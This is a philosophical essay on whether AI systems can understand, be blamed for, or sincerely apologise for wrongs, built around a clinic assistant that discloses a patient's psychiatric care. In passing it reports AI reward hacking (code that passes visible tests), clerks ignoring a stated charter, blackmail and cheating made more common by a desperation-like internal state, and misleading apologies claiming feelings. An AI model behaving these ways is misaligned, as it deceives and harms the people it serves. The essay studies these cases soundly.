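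The broader claim that valuing requires feeling does not depend on pain. Véliz calls her view Humean, after David Hume's doctrine that beliefs cannot move us to act without passions. But Hume also thought that some passions are calm, and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. If a calm passion could move us to act with hardly any feeling, one can ask whether something could move an agent to act with none. Véliz would say that this wouldn't be valuing, but the two sides may mean different things by "valuing".

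Some of her descriptions fit older systems better than current ones. She writes that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, but people now change language models' answers by arguing with them, sometimes too easily. This would not change her conclusion, since she thinks an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason, but it removes one outward difference that made the conclusion seem obvious. She also worries that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we hold responsible, though it isn't evidence about what a system understands.

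### Haugeland and Smith on commitment

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, develops the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the summary of a talk, Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculating rationality at which computers excel, including those that learn from data. He contrasts it with judgment, which the University of Toronto summarises as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

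A program that has learned from millions of photographs can sort pictures with cats from pictures without them. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that Smith still counts this as reckoning rather than judgment, because the outcome means nothing to the program. He argues that to judge something to be so, a system must do more than produce an answer that others can mark right or wrong. It must also be committed to getting the answer right, and so be prepared to give up a convenient answer if it turns out to be false. Only a system to which something matters can have such a commitment. On this view, nothing matters to existing computers, so they do not judge anything, including that someone was wronged.

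This argument also depends on the sentence in bold, but that sentence requires something different from what Véliz requires. On this account, judgment is dispassionate. A good auditor can be committed to accurate figures without any warmth towards the company, and a good judge may have to set her feelings aside. So a system's commitment might consist in what it does, such as looking for its own mistakes, noticing when two results conflict and refusing to cover up the conflict.

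Models now do some of this when they rework a proof that has failed a check. The models that learned to write code which passed the visible test without solving the problem did the reverse, because they pursued the score rather than the task. A model that reported an incorrect test, even though exploiting it would have raised its score, would come closer to what Haugeland wanted, but he might still deny that anything mattered to the model. Some philosophers, including Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, who connect responsibility with vulnerability, would say that things matter only to a being with something of its own to lose.

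### Soldiers and right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Suppose such a weapon attacked exactly the people whom the laws of war allow soldiers to attack. The three philosophers think that something would still be wrong with using it. They compare it with a racist soldier who joins the army because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would rather not send this man to war, even though his conduct is faultless. Their argument runs as follows:

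1. Those who make decisions about killing in war should act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or must take some consideration to count in favour of the act.
3. **Machines cannot do either.**
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions.

They do not think that the objection always wins. A weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might be worth using anyway.

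The premise in bold was easier to accept for the machines they had in mind, which had narrow abilities and could not hold a conversation. A language model can at least state that the patient has not agreed and then decline to answer. The stated consideration may have nothing to do with the choice, as with the AI clerks that quoted a charter and hired the cheapest crew. But researchers can test whether it does by changing whether the patient agreed and checking whether the decision changes too. If her agreement controlled the decision across many unfamiliar cases, a sceptic would have to explain what more is needed to *treat* her agreement as a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it takes a mental attitude that no artificial system can have. Someone who thinks attitudes are just states that influence behaviour in a certain way will think nothing more is needed.

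### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) use that second view of attitudes in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* to help argue that some machines can show a lack of good will. In one of their cases, Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, finds a man lying in the road on a dark, narrow lane. He can't drive around the man, turning back would take time, his passengers aren't looking, and nobody will find out. He runs the man over. In another, Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, detects a man lying in the road under the same conditions, calculates that driving on is the most efficient option, and drives on.

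Nearly everyone would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues ask why the same should not be true of Tesber, and answer with a theory by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, a person's quality of will depends on their *intrinsic desires*, the things they want for their own sake. Good will is an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, or for some part of it, such as relieving suffering or telling the truth. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the lack of such a desire, or an intrinsic desire for what is wrong or bad, explains it.

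The argument therefore works only if Tesber can have intrinsic desires. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one represents as likely to bring something about, Tesber desires profit. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desires with learning. For example, when Louis dances with Ella and steps correctly, she smiles, and her smile strengthens the connection in him between her step and his. On their theory, to desire smiles intrinsically is to have a learning system that responds to them in this way. Many AI systems learn from rewards, so they would have intrinsic desires on this theory. Altehenger and colleagues concede that it is less clear whether AI systems can have intrinsic desires if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure.

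Altehenger and colleagues must also show that the missing desire *explains* what Tesber did. Crops may fail because no rain came, but it would be silly to blame the failure on the absence of aliens bringing eternal life to Earth, even if such aliens would have saved the crops. Rain could easily have come, but the aliens could not. Similarly, Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped. A toddler could not so easily have had that desire, so their account avoids blaming toddlers.

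The blame they have in mind is only judging Tesber ruthless and disapproving of it. They do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. They also don't think it matters that engineers made Tesber ruthless, since a man whose upbringing made him ruthless is still ruthless.

The theory is harder to apply to a language model than to the taxi, because developers usually stop changing a model's weights before people use it. Once a clinic assistant's weights are fixed, it has no working system that strengthens connections when something good happens, so it is unclear whether it desires anything on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. It might still have desires in the other sense, as dispositions to bring things about.

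More importantly, Tesber could lack good will without understanding anything about the wrong. It need not know that the man has a claim not to be killed, or even that killing him is bad. It represents him as something that would take time to avoid. The explanation depends on Tesber lacking a desire, and Tesber can lack it without having the concept of what it lacks. Travis, by contrast, presumably knows that he is killing someone who has a right to live, which is part of why we find him so appalling.

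Good will does not guarantee understanding either. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that wants to relieve suffering for its own sake. If it told the woman's husband about her psychiatrist because he was sick with worry, it would be acting on a good desire but missing that the news was hers to share. The robot would have something like the fourth part of grasping a wrong without the third. The con man who knows exactly whom he is cheating is the reverse case. If both are possible, caring and understanding can each exist without the other, at least to some degree. Gaita would reply that the con man doesn't fully understand. The best human evidence on that question comes from people with psychopathic traits.

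### Knowing without caring

Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, scored from an interview and the prisoner's records. If people who score highly know what is wrong but don't care, then knowing doesn't require caring. If they don't know, the arguments of Gaita and Véliz gain some support.

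James Blair (1995) tested whether 10 psychopathic men and 10 non-psychopathic men in British secure hospitals distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. The non-psychopathic men made the usual distinction, but the psychopathic men did not. They tended to say that breaches of convention would be wrong even if the rules allowed them. Blair had predicted the opposite mistake, that they would say hurting people would be all right if the rules allowed it. He suggested that they wanted to be released and were trying to show that they had learned the rules. They were also much less likely than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

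Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test to remove the advantage of condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were moral transgressions and half conventional, and asked them to say which were which. A prisoner who called every act a moral transgression would misclassify half of them. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately prisoners classified the acts, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) reviewed studies with more than 4,000 participants and found only a small association between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements.

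So the claim that psychopathic people cannot tell wrongs from breaches of convention has weak support. But sorting a list is an easy test of moral understanding. Someone could pass by knowing how other people classify the acts, much as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. Blair's finding about explanations bears more directly on whether these men saw what was wrong with hurting people, but it came from only ten men, and they may have had other reasons for not mentioning the victim in their explanations.

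Neil Levy (2007) used the earlier findings to argue that psychopaths are not morally responsible. On his view, they know that others forbid certain acts but cannot grasp the special wrongness of harming someone, so theft seems to them rather like a parking offence. Véliz cites Levy when she argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. The 2012 study undermines much of the evidence for Levy's premise, but the premise could still be true.

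The sorting test does not bear on the claims of Gary Watson (2011) and David Shoemaker (2015). Watson thinks that a psychopath can be truly cruel, so that his acts reflect badly on him, yet be unable to see other people's interests as making any claim on him. Demanding that he acknowledge a wrong would then be pointless. Shoemaker similarly separates judging someone's character from holding him accountable. He thinks accountability requires the ability to take up another person's point of view and feel how things matter from there. Matthew Talbert thinks the psychopath is open to blame despite these inabilities, because a man who knows that his act will injure someone and gives the injury no weight shows contempt for her, whether or not he could have seen things differently.

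If Watson is right, psychopaths have much of the first two parts of grasping a wrong but lack the third. They can say that an act was wrong and why people object to it, but they don't see that the victim has standing to complain. The same may be true of a language model. But the evidence about psychopaths is partly circular, because callousness and lack of remorse are among the traits researchers use to identify them.

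The comparison with AI breaks down because psychopathic people feel pleasure, anger and at least some pain, and they know from experience what it is like to be cheated. They can therefore show what happens when a person lacks concern for others, but not what happens when a being feels nothing at all. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and she suggests that psychopaths' callousness may be connected with a reduced sensitivity to pain. No human case exists of someone who has never felt anything but can discuss betrayal fluently.

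Psychopaths and language models also tend to go wrong for different reasons. A psychopath hurts people because he wants something and their pain doesn't hold him back. A language model may reveal a secret with nothing to gain, because doing so resembles answers that scored well in training. It may also behave perfectly as long as its training favors good behavior, whereas researchers find psychopaths mainly among people who have done harm. And a prisoner who sorts transgressions correctly has probably not read thousands of descriptions of the test, as a language model may have.

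### Emotion-like states in language models

Véliz argued that algorithms cannot have moral emotions such as guilt, because they feel nothing. Researchers have since found states in language models that do some of what emotions do in people. This finding concerns the states' *functional role*, meaning what causes them and what they cause. Whether a model feels anything when it is in such a state is a separate question about *felt experience*. For example, danger triggers a state in a smoke alarm that causes a warning, but people don't think the alarm feels afraid.

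Some studies give models questionnaires. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after it read accounts of traumatic events. Its average score rose from about 31 to 68, and fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. This shows that distressing text changes the model's answers, as one would expect of any system that continues text in a consistent tone, but it is little evidence of what happens inside the model.

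In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Ala Tak and colleagues (2025) drew on the theory that people's emotions depend on how they appraise a situation, for example on whether it is pleasant and who caused it. When they altered a model's internal representation of such appraisals, the emotion it attributed to a person changed in roughly the ways the theory predicts. This is relevant to guilt, which differs from sadness partly in the thought that *I* did this. But the models were inferring what someone else felt, which a person can do without caring or feeling anything.

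In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such representations affect a model's own behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and recorded the internal pattern that went with each emotion. When a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for fear grew stronger as the dose became dangerous. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail and cheating on programming tasks more common, while strengthening the pattern for calm made them rarer. The researchers call these patterns functional emotions and say that the results do not show whether the model feels anything. The patterns also seem to follow whatever emotion matters to the text at that moment, including a character's, rather than a lasting mood.

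This is a reason to reject the claim that models contain nothing like emotion, but a weaker reason to think that they care about anyone, because desperation made the model behave worse. To test for something that works like remorse, researchers could let the clinic's assistant find three entries in its own log: the call to the employer, a similar call that the patient had requested, and the misspelt street name. They could check whether a pattern for guilt was strong only for the first, then suppress the pattern and see whether the assistant still told the woman what it had done and tried to put it right. The model would have a state with much of the functional role of remorse if the guilt pattern depended on whether she had consented and drove the repair, but not if it only made the letter sound more apologetic.

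Arpaly and Schroeder could take the first result as some evidence of good will, since their account of desire does not mention feeling. Gaita describes remorse as *pained* recognition, and for him and Véliz the result would leave out what matters most, which is feeling. Experiments on functional roles cannot settle this disagreement alone, because scientists and philosophers disagree about which physical or functional properties feelings depend on. Altehenger and colleagues infer from this that nobody can yet rule out feeling in AI systems. For the same reason, nobody can yet infer feeling from a pattern that functions like guilt.

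## What an AI system can offer the person it has wronged

Even if the clinic's assistant had a state that worked like guilt, the woman whose employer now knows about her psychiatrist might ask what good that would do her. She may want someone to explain the call, admit that it wronged her, apologise, face some consequence for it, or make sure that it never happens again. A receptionist who had made the call could do all of this. The assistant could do some of it and imitate more, but the clinic and the developers would have to do the rest.

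### Explanations and answers

She might begin by asking the assistant why it told him. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, suggests that engineers could build some devices to recognise when someone is demanding an answer and to give one, an ability he calls technological answerability. For example, if the lights go dim in an elderly woman's house, she could ask her robotic assistant why, and it might reply that she sleeps better when the evening begins at seven.

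Tigard distinguishes answers from full explanations. Even the designers of a neural network may be unable to say exactly how it produced an output, but people seldom want to know that. If you ask a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Sorry, I have a cold" is a good enough answer, while a remark about needing to breathe is not. An answer can be an excuse, a justification or a plain acknowledgement. Tigard draws on the philosopher Michael McKenna, who compares holding someone responsible to a conversation in which one person acts, the person affected objects, and the first gives some account of what he did.

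Language models can already take part in such a conversation, but what they say may be false. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024) points out that these models often make things up when someone challenges them to explain their mistakes. People do this too, usually without noticing. The woman would learn more from a record of what the assistant had open at the time and what instructions it was following. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges 2024) mentions a proposal to give AI systems something like an aircraft's flight recorder. With such a record, the clinic might be able to tell her that the assistant had her calendar open and that nobody had instructed it to check who was calling.

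A record would also serve as a kind of acknowledgement. Like many of Herman's interviewees, the woman may need proof if she wants to show that her employer knew about the psychiatrist when he promoted someone else. A transcript of the call would give her that proof even if no one confessed.

The value of an answer also depends on who decides what the device may say. In another of Tigard's examples, a listener asks a music app why it recommended a song. The app might reply that she seemed to like similar music, or that a record label had paid to reach listeners like her. If both are true, the company has an obvious reason to prefer the first reply. Tigard accepts that such devices could deceive people, and he wants their answers to remain recognisably different from human ones. He doesn't claim that giving answers makes a device a moral agent.

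### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, not by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with war crimes, but Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what the aircraft did.

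Kneer and Christen set out Sparrow's reasoning in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). The programmer and the commanding officer don't control what an autonomous aircraft decides, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The aircraft isn't responsible either, because only something that others can punish can be morally responsible. Punishment means making an offender suffer for what he did, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

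Critics reply that a commander who sends out a weapon knowing he can't predict its behaviour is responsible for that decision. The usual response is that such a weapon may still make fewer mistakes overall than the alternatives, in which case sending it might have been the right decision.

Sparrow's point about suffering is easier to accept. If the army scrapped the aircraft and deleted its software, the soldiers' families would hardly feel that the pilot had been punished. But the lack of suffering may not be what would leave them unsatisfied. In the experiments on revenge, an offender's suffering satisfied people much more reliably when the offender also understood the reason for it. A machine that understood the wrong but felt no pain might therefore give victims part of what they want, while one that merely broke down would give them very little.

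John Danaher (2016) thinks that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. If the agent is a machine that can't deserve punishment, and no human deserves it either, there is nobody they can rightly punish. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. He warns that people may then punish someone who took every reasonable precaution, or that manufacturers may encourage them to blame the machine. People may also lose trust in the law if their wish for punishment often goes unsatisfied.

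People seem to want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents, each of whom read about an offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a person, working either under supervision or alone. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 2.41 for human offenders and 1.42 for machines. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, with an average rating of 0.54, against 1.92 for people.

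Participants also doubted that punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.89 for the idea that punishment would achieve retribution and −0.75 for the idea that it would deter the machine from further offences. They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55), but those who thought so were no more likely to want it punished, so a wish to reform the machine doesn't seem to explain the wish to punish it. Most participants also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to compensate its victim. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, supported these findings.

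It is hard to know what participants meant when they said a program deserved punishment. Some may have pictured engineers switching it off, and others may only have meant that the offence was serious. But those who expected punishment to deter or achieve retribution wanted more of it, so at least some seem to have meant the word in its ordinary sense.

### Who gets the blame

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system that made its own decisions. All participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

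Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, with the largest difference in Germany and the smallest in the United States. But they were still willing to call a machine morally responsible, contrary to what Sparrow had expected. The average rating for EMEX2 was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan.

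In all three countries, participants also held the general more responsible when he sent EMEX2 than when he sent Woods. The average responsibility assigned to pilot and general together hardly changed. It looks as though people have a set amount of responsibility to assign, and give more of it to the commander when the pilot is a machine. They did not give him all of it, since the general who sent EMEX2 still received less than Woods did.

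This result supports part of Danaher's warning. If people are willing to hold software responsible, a company could benefit from encouraging them to do so. But blaming the machine did not reduce the general's blame, which was greater than it would have been for a human pilot's crime. The study is also weaker evidence about retribution than its title suggests, because participants answered questions about responsibility, not about whether EMEX2 or the general should suffer for the crime.

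### What blame can still do

Altehenger and Menges agree with Sparrow that blame can't harm today's AI systems. It causes them no pain, and there is little reason to think it frustrates any desires. Altehenger and Menges don't consider this a problem, because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer for its own sake. They argue that blame does other valuable things, and that most of these are still possible when the target is a machine.

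Blaming an AI system can change its behaviour. The system might pass complaints on to a supervisor who reprograms it, or it might learn from them directly. Altehenger and Menges think machines could even be better than people at changing in response to blame, since people often know what they should do but fail to do it, or respond by accusing someone else. This seems too optimistic about language models, which can also accept a standard in conversation and ignore it in practice, as the AI clerks did.

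Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act, and the wrongdoer doesn't have to take part. People still discuss and condemn what American slaveholders did, although the slaveholders can't reply. Altehenger and Menges apply this idea to a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who blame the car stand up for themselves, show that they care about one another's safety, and let victims know that others are on their side. The car's owners can also change how they relate to it, as an employer might stop trusting a butler with the staff plan after he neglected it.

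Altehenger and Menges conclude only that there is *some* reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. For example, blaming a machine may draw attention away from a designer or company that deserves the blame. They reply that sometimes nobody else is at fault, and that sometimes a bystander needs to support the victim immediately, when the real culprit is elsewhere.

Much of this, however, comes to the wronged person from other people. If a friend tells the woman, "That thing had no business telling him", she may feel less alone, but the friend could have supported her just as well by blaming the clinic. The machine contributes only by being something to blame. It would contribute more if it changed its behaviour or took part in the conversation itself. Altehenger and Menges doubted that systems like ChatGPT could yet take part in such a conversation, because these systems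 could not explain their decisions and it was unclear whether they could ask for forgiveness.

### The people behind the system

Vallor and Vierkant think philosophers have misidentified what is special about holding AI systems responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) traced the problem to knowledge and control, since the designers of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it will do. But people also lack much of this knowledge about themselves and control over what they do, and we still hold one another responsible. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and stereotypes affect people's decisions without their noticing, although researchers dispute how well some of these findings hold up.

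Following the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, Vallor and Vierkant justify this practice by its future effects. Being responsible, they write, is more like being good at mountain biking than like being lactose intolerant. It is a skill that people have to maintain, partly by noticing how others respond to them. Blame can make someone more careful next time even if he could not have prevented the harm this time, and even if he never learns why he acted as he did.

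For this to work, Vallor and Vierkant argue, both people must be vulnerable. The injured person has suffered from the other's use of power. The wrongdoer is open to shame, guilt and the loss of other people's trust, so their anger can move him. Each can hurt the other and has to take account of that, so the injured person has duties too, such as treating the wrongdoer with some respect and listening to his answer.

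They illustrate this with two diagnoses. In the first, a doctor misses a patient's disease, and the patient is left with a permanent disability. The doctor can't say why she missed it, even in hindsight. But both know that she must answer for it, and the patient's sense of betrayal may lead her to check her guesses with a colleague in future. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system, which makes the same mistake. The only medical professional involved works on a team with engineers and data scientists, and checks a sample of the system's results from time to time. No one on the team has met the patient, and it isn't clear that any of them owes the patient an answer.

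Vallor and Vierkant then change the second case so that one doctor invented, built and deployed the system alone. She may be just as unable to explain the diagnosis, but she is clearly the one who must answer for it. So the trouble in the original case came from dividing the work among many people, not from anyone's ignorance of how the system works.

Vallor and Vierkant think a machine isn't vulnerable to blame because it has no feelings for blame to affect. But the people who make and run it are often out of reach too. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline passenger who takes his anger to the desk after his flight is cancelled. The agent there didn't cause the problem, knows no more than the passenger can see on his own phone, and has almost no power to help. She can still feel his anger, but it won't make her or the airline more responsible. They think this arrangement wrongs the agent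 too, because it denies her the chance to act responsibly when someone needs her to.

The clinic's receptionist may be in much the same position when the woman rings to complain. If the manager chose the assistant and gave it access to patients' files, he is closer to the doctor who built her own system. A small clinic may therefore have someone who can answer properly to the woman, while a large hospital that buys its assistant from a chain of suppliers may not. Vallor and Vierkant note that large companies and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, but they expect AI to make it worse by splitting up decisions that one person used to make.

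Maximilian Kiener, whom Vallor and Vierkant discuss, proposes a partial remedy. He thinks that people who helped to make or use an AI system can *take* responsibility for harm it has caused, even if they were not at fault. Saying so creates a new obligation, as a promise does. If the manager did this, he would owe the woman an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some effort to find out how she is, without accepting that he deserves punishment. Kiener limits this power to people who had some part in the harm, because a stranger's offer would mean little to her and might insult her.

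If taking responsibility is optional, people may decline, though employers could make it a condition of certain jobs. Vallor and Vierkant object that the proposal doesn't fully address why it matters *who* is responsible. Someone who volunteers to answer to the woman but can neither explain what happened nor change anything would be like the airline's desk agent. Vallor and Vierkant admit that they have diagnosed the problem but don't have a complete solution.

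### Whether changing in response to blame is enough

If the point of blame is to improve future conduct, a system that behaves better after people blame it might seem to meet the condition. The philosopher Dane Gogoshin defends a view of this kind. She holds that a machine belongs to the moral community if it can reliably follow moral norms, and that engineers have plausible ways to build such a machine.

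Vallor and Vierkant reject this because blame aims to develop people who understand why others object and keep adjusting their behaviour accordingly. In their view, a machine's good behaviour comes entirely from the understanding of the people who design, use and regulate it. They cite the philosopher Per-Erik Milam, who points out that an asteroid doesn't become responsible just because someone can steer it away from Earth.

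Suppose the clinic's assistant learned directly from complaints. The woman complains about the call, the system treats her complaint as a penalty, and such disclosures become rarer. The next day a man complains because the assistant would not tell him when his former wife sees her doctor. If the system responds only to complaints, it will become more willing to disclose. It has changed in response to blame both times without distinguishing who had a legitimate claim.

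A better system might accept the woman's complaint, reject the man's, give the right reasons and handle unfamiliar complaints equally well. It would be hard to dismiss complaining to such a system as steering an asteroid. Vallor and Vierkant think it highly unlikely that a machine could keep up a moral skill, but their reason is that today's systems don't understand norms or the reasons behind people's responses. Someone who is unsure whether models understand such things can't use that premise to settle the matter.

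The better system would still not be vulnerable in their sense, because it would have nothing to fear from the woman's anger. Developers could make her anger lower its reward or get it deleted, but it would be vulnerable only if it minded these consequences.

The condition is therefore better at explaining why blame works between people than at testing for understanding. A dictator who is beyond anyone's reach may know exactly whom he has wronged. An equally invulnerable machine might also understand the wrong it has done, but the person it wronged would lack an important means of making it care.

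### Hurt and forgiveness with AI companions

These arguments mostly concern how people *should* respond to machines. De Ruiter (2026) studied how some people do respond. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, she interviewed 11 people twice each about an AI companion that was important in their lives. Six used Replika, an app designed for companionship, and five used ChatGPT. Eight described the relationship as romantic. She found most of them through social media groups, so the interviews show what such relationships can be like but not how common any response is.

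Her interviewees alternated between treating the companion as someone and as a program. A woman she calls Chloe was hurt when her companion said something disparaging. She could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but instead she asked it whether it really saw her that way. In Strawson's terms, she seems not to have taken the objective attitude, although she said she knew it was an algorithm.

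Forgiveness hardly came up. Sabrina said she was more "forgiving" when ChatGPT forgot something than when her husband did, because OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to forget between conversations, whereas her husband had not been paying attention. De Ruiter points out that this is excusing rather than forgiving, because forgiving someone requires believing that they did wrong. Another woman, Georgia, sometimes got angry when her AI companion told her untrue things. She then made allowances for how it worked and partly blamed herself for forgetting this.

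If the woman at the clinic reacted like Sabrina, she would stop resenting the assistant as soon as someone explained how it worked. That might spare her some pointless anger. But excusing the assistant doesn't excuse the people who gave it her file. She would also be mistaken to blame herself, as Georgia did, for not understanding the technology.

Some interviewees felt that they had wronged their companions. Chloe persuaded hers to have an erotic conversation that the app discouraged, felt bad about it the next morning and apologised for "pushing your boundaries". Lisa, a student who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, felt guilty about ordering it to summarise articles. She reminded herself that it would not feel bad, then said that it "really won't feel *that* bad". Their feelings show that someone can know how such a system works and still respond to it as if it could be wronged, so a person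 might also respond to its apology as if it were a friend's. The feelings are not evidence that the companions had been wronged.

### Sincere, useful and misleading apologies

In a sincere apology, the speaker accepts that he did wrong and rejects the attitude that led him to do it. De Ruiter writes that AI companions can apologise for hurtful remarks, but that AI still seems unable to feel bad about them or understand the harm. Her interviews can't establish that inability, because they cover users' experience and not what happens inside a model. If Gaita is right that remorse is a pained recognition of what one did, an apology without feeling is never fully sincere. Someone who thinks that good will consists in what a system is disposed to want and do could accept that a machine's apology might be sincere, but would need far more evidence than a well-worded apology.

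An apology can be useful whether or not it is sincere. The assistant might write to the woman: "On Tuesday I told your employer that you see a psychiatrist. You had not agreed to this, and I should not have told him. I have reported the call to the manager, who will ring you today." The assistant tells her what her employer knows, acknowledges that the information was hers to share, and directs her to someone who can do more. If the manager has been sent the report and does ring her, everything in the letter could be true even if the assistant feels nothing. The assistant also asks for nothing in return, whereas one of Herman's interviewees expected her brother to ask for something in return for his apology.

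The assistant could as easily write: "I feel terrible about what happened. I have learned from it and will never do it again." This would be misleading, though the woman might find it more comforting. Nobody has established that such systems feel anything. If the developers haven't changed the model, it has not learned from the call in any lasting way. It may also have no record of its promise when the next employer rings, just as Sabrina's companion forgot what she had told it once she opened a new conversation.

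A comforting apology of this kind might well succeed, as the computer's repentant message did in the anagram experiment. A useful follow-up would test how students respond when they know that a program wrote the message. If they were satisfied only after hearing that its developers had since made it share fairly, they would be treating the apology as information about how the program will behave. Students who were still dissatisfied would want something that the developers couldn't supply by improving its conduct.

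The same letter can also be sincere or misleading depending on how people use it. If the manager asks the assistant for a draft, corrects it and means what it says, the apology is his, just as a condolence card can be sincere when someone else wrote the verse. If he signs the draft without reading it, the facts may still help the woman, but his signature falsely implies that he has thought about what happened to her. If the clinic sends an accurate letter in the assistant's name so that she will blame the software, the letter misleads her about who is responsible. The manager could avoid this by saying in the letter that he gave the assistant her file, and by including his telephone number so that she can speak to someone capable of shame if she is still angry.
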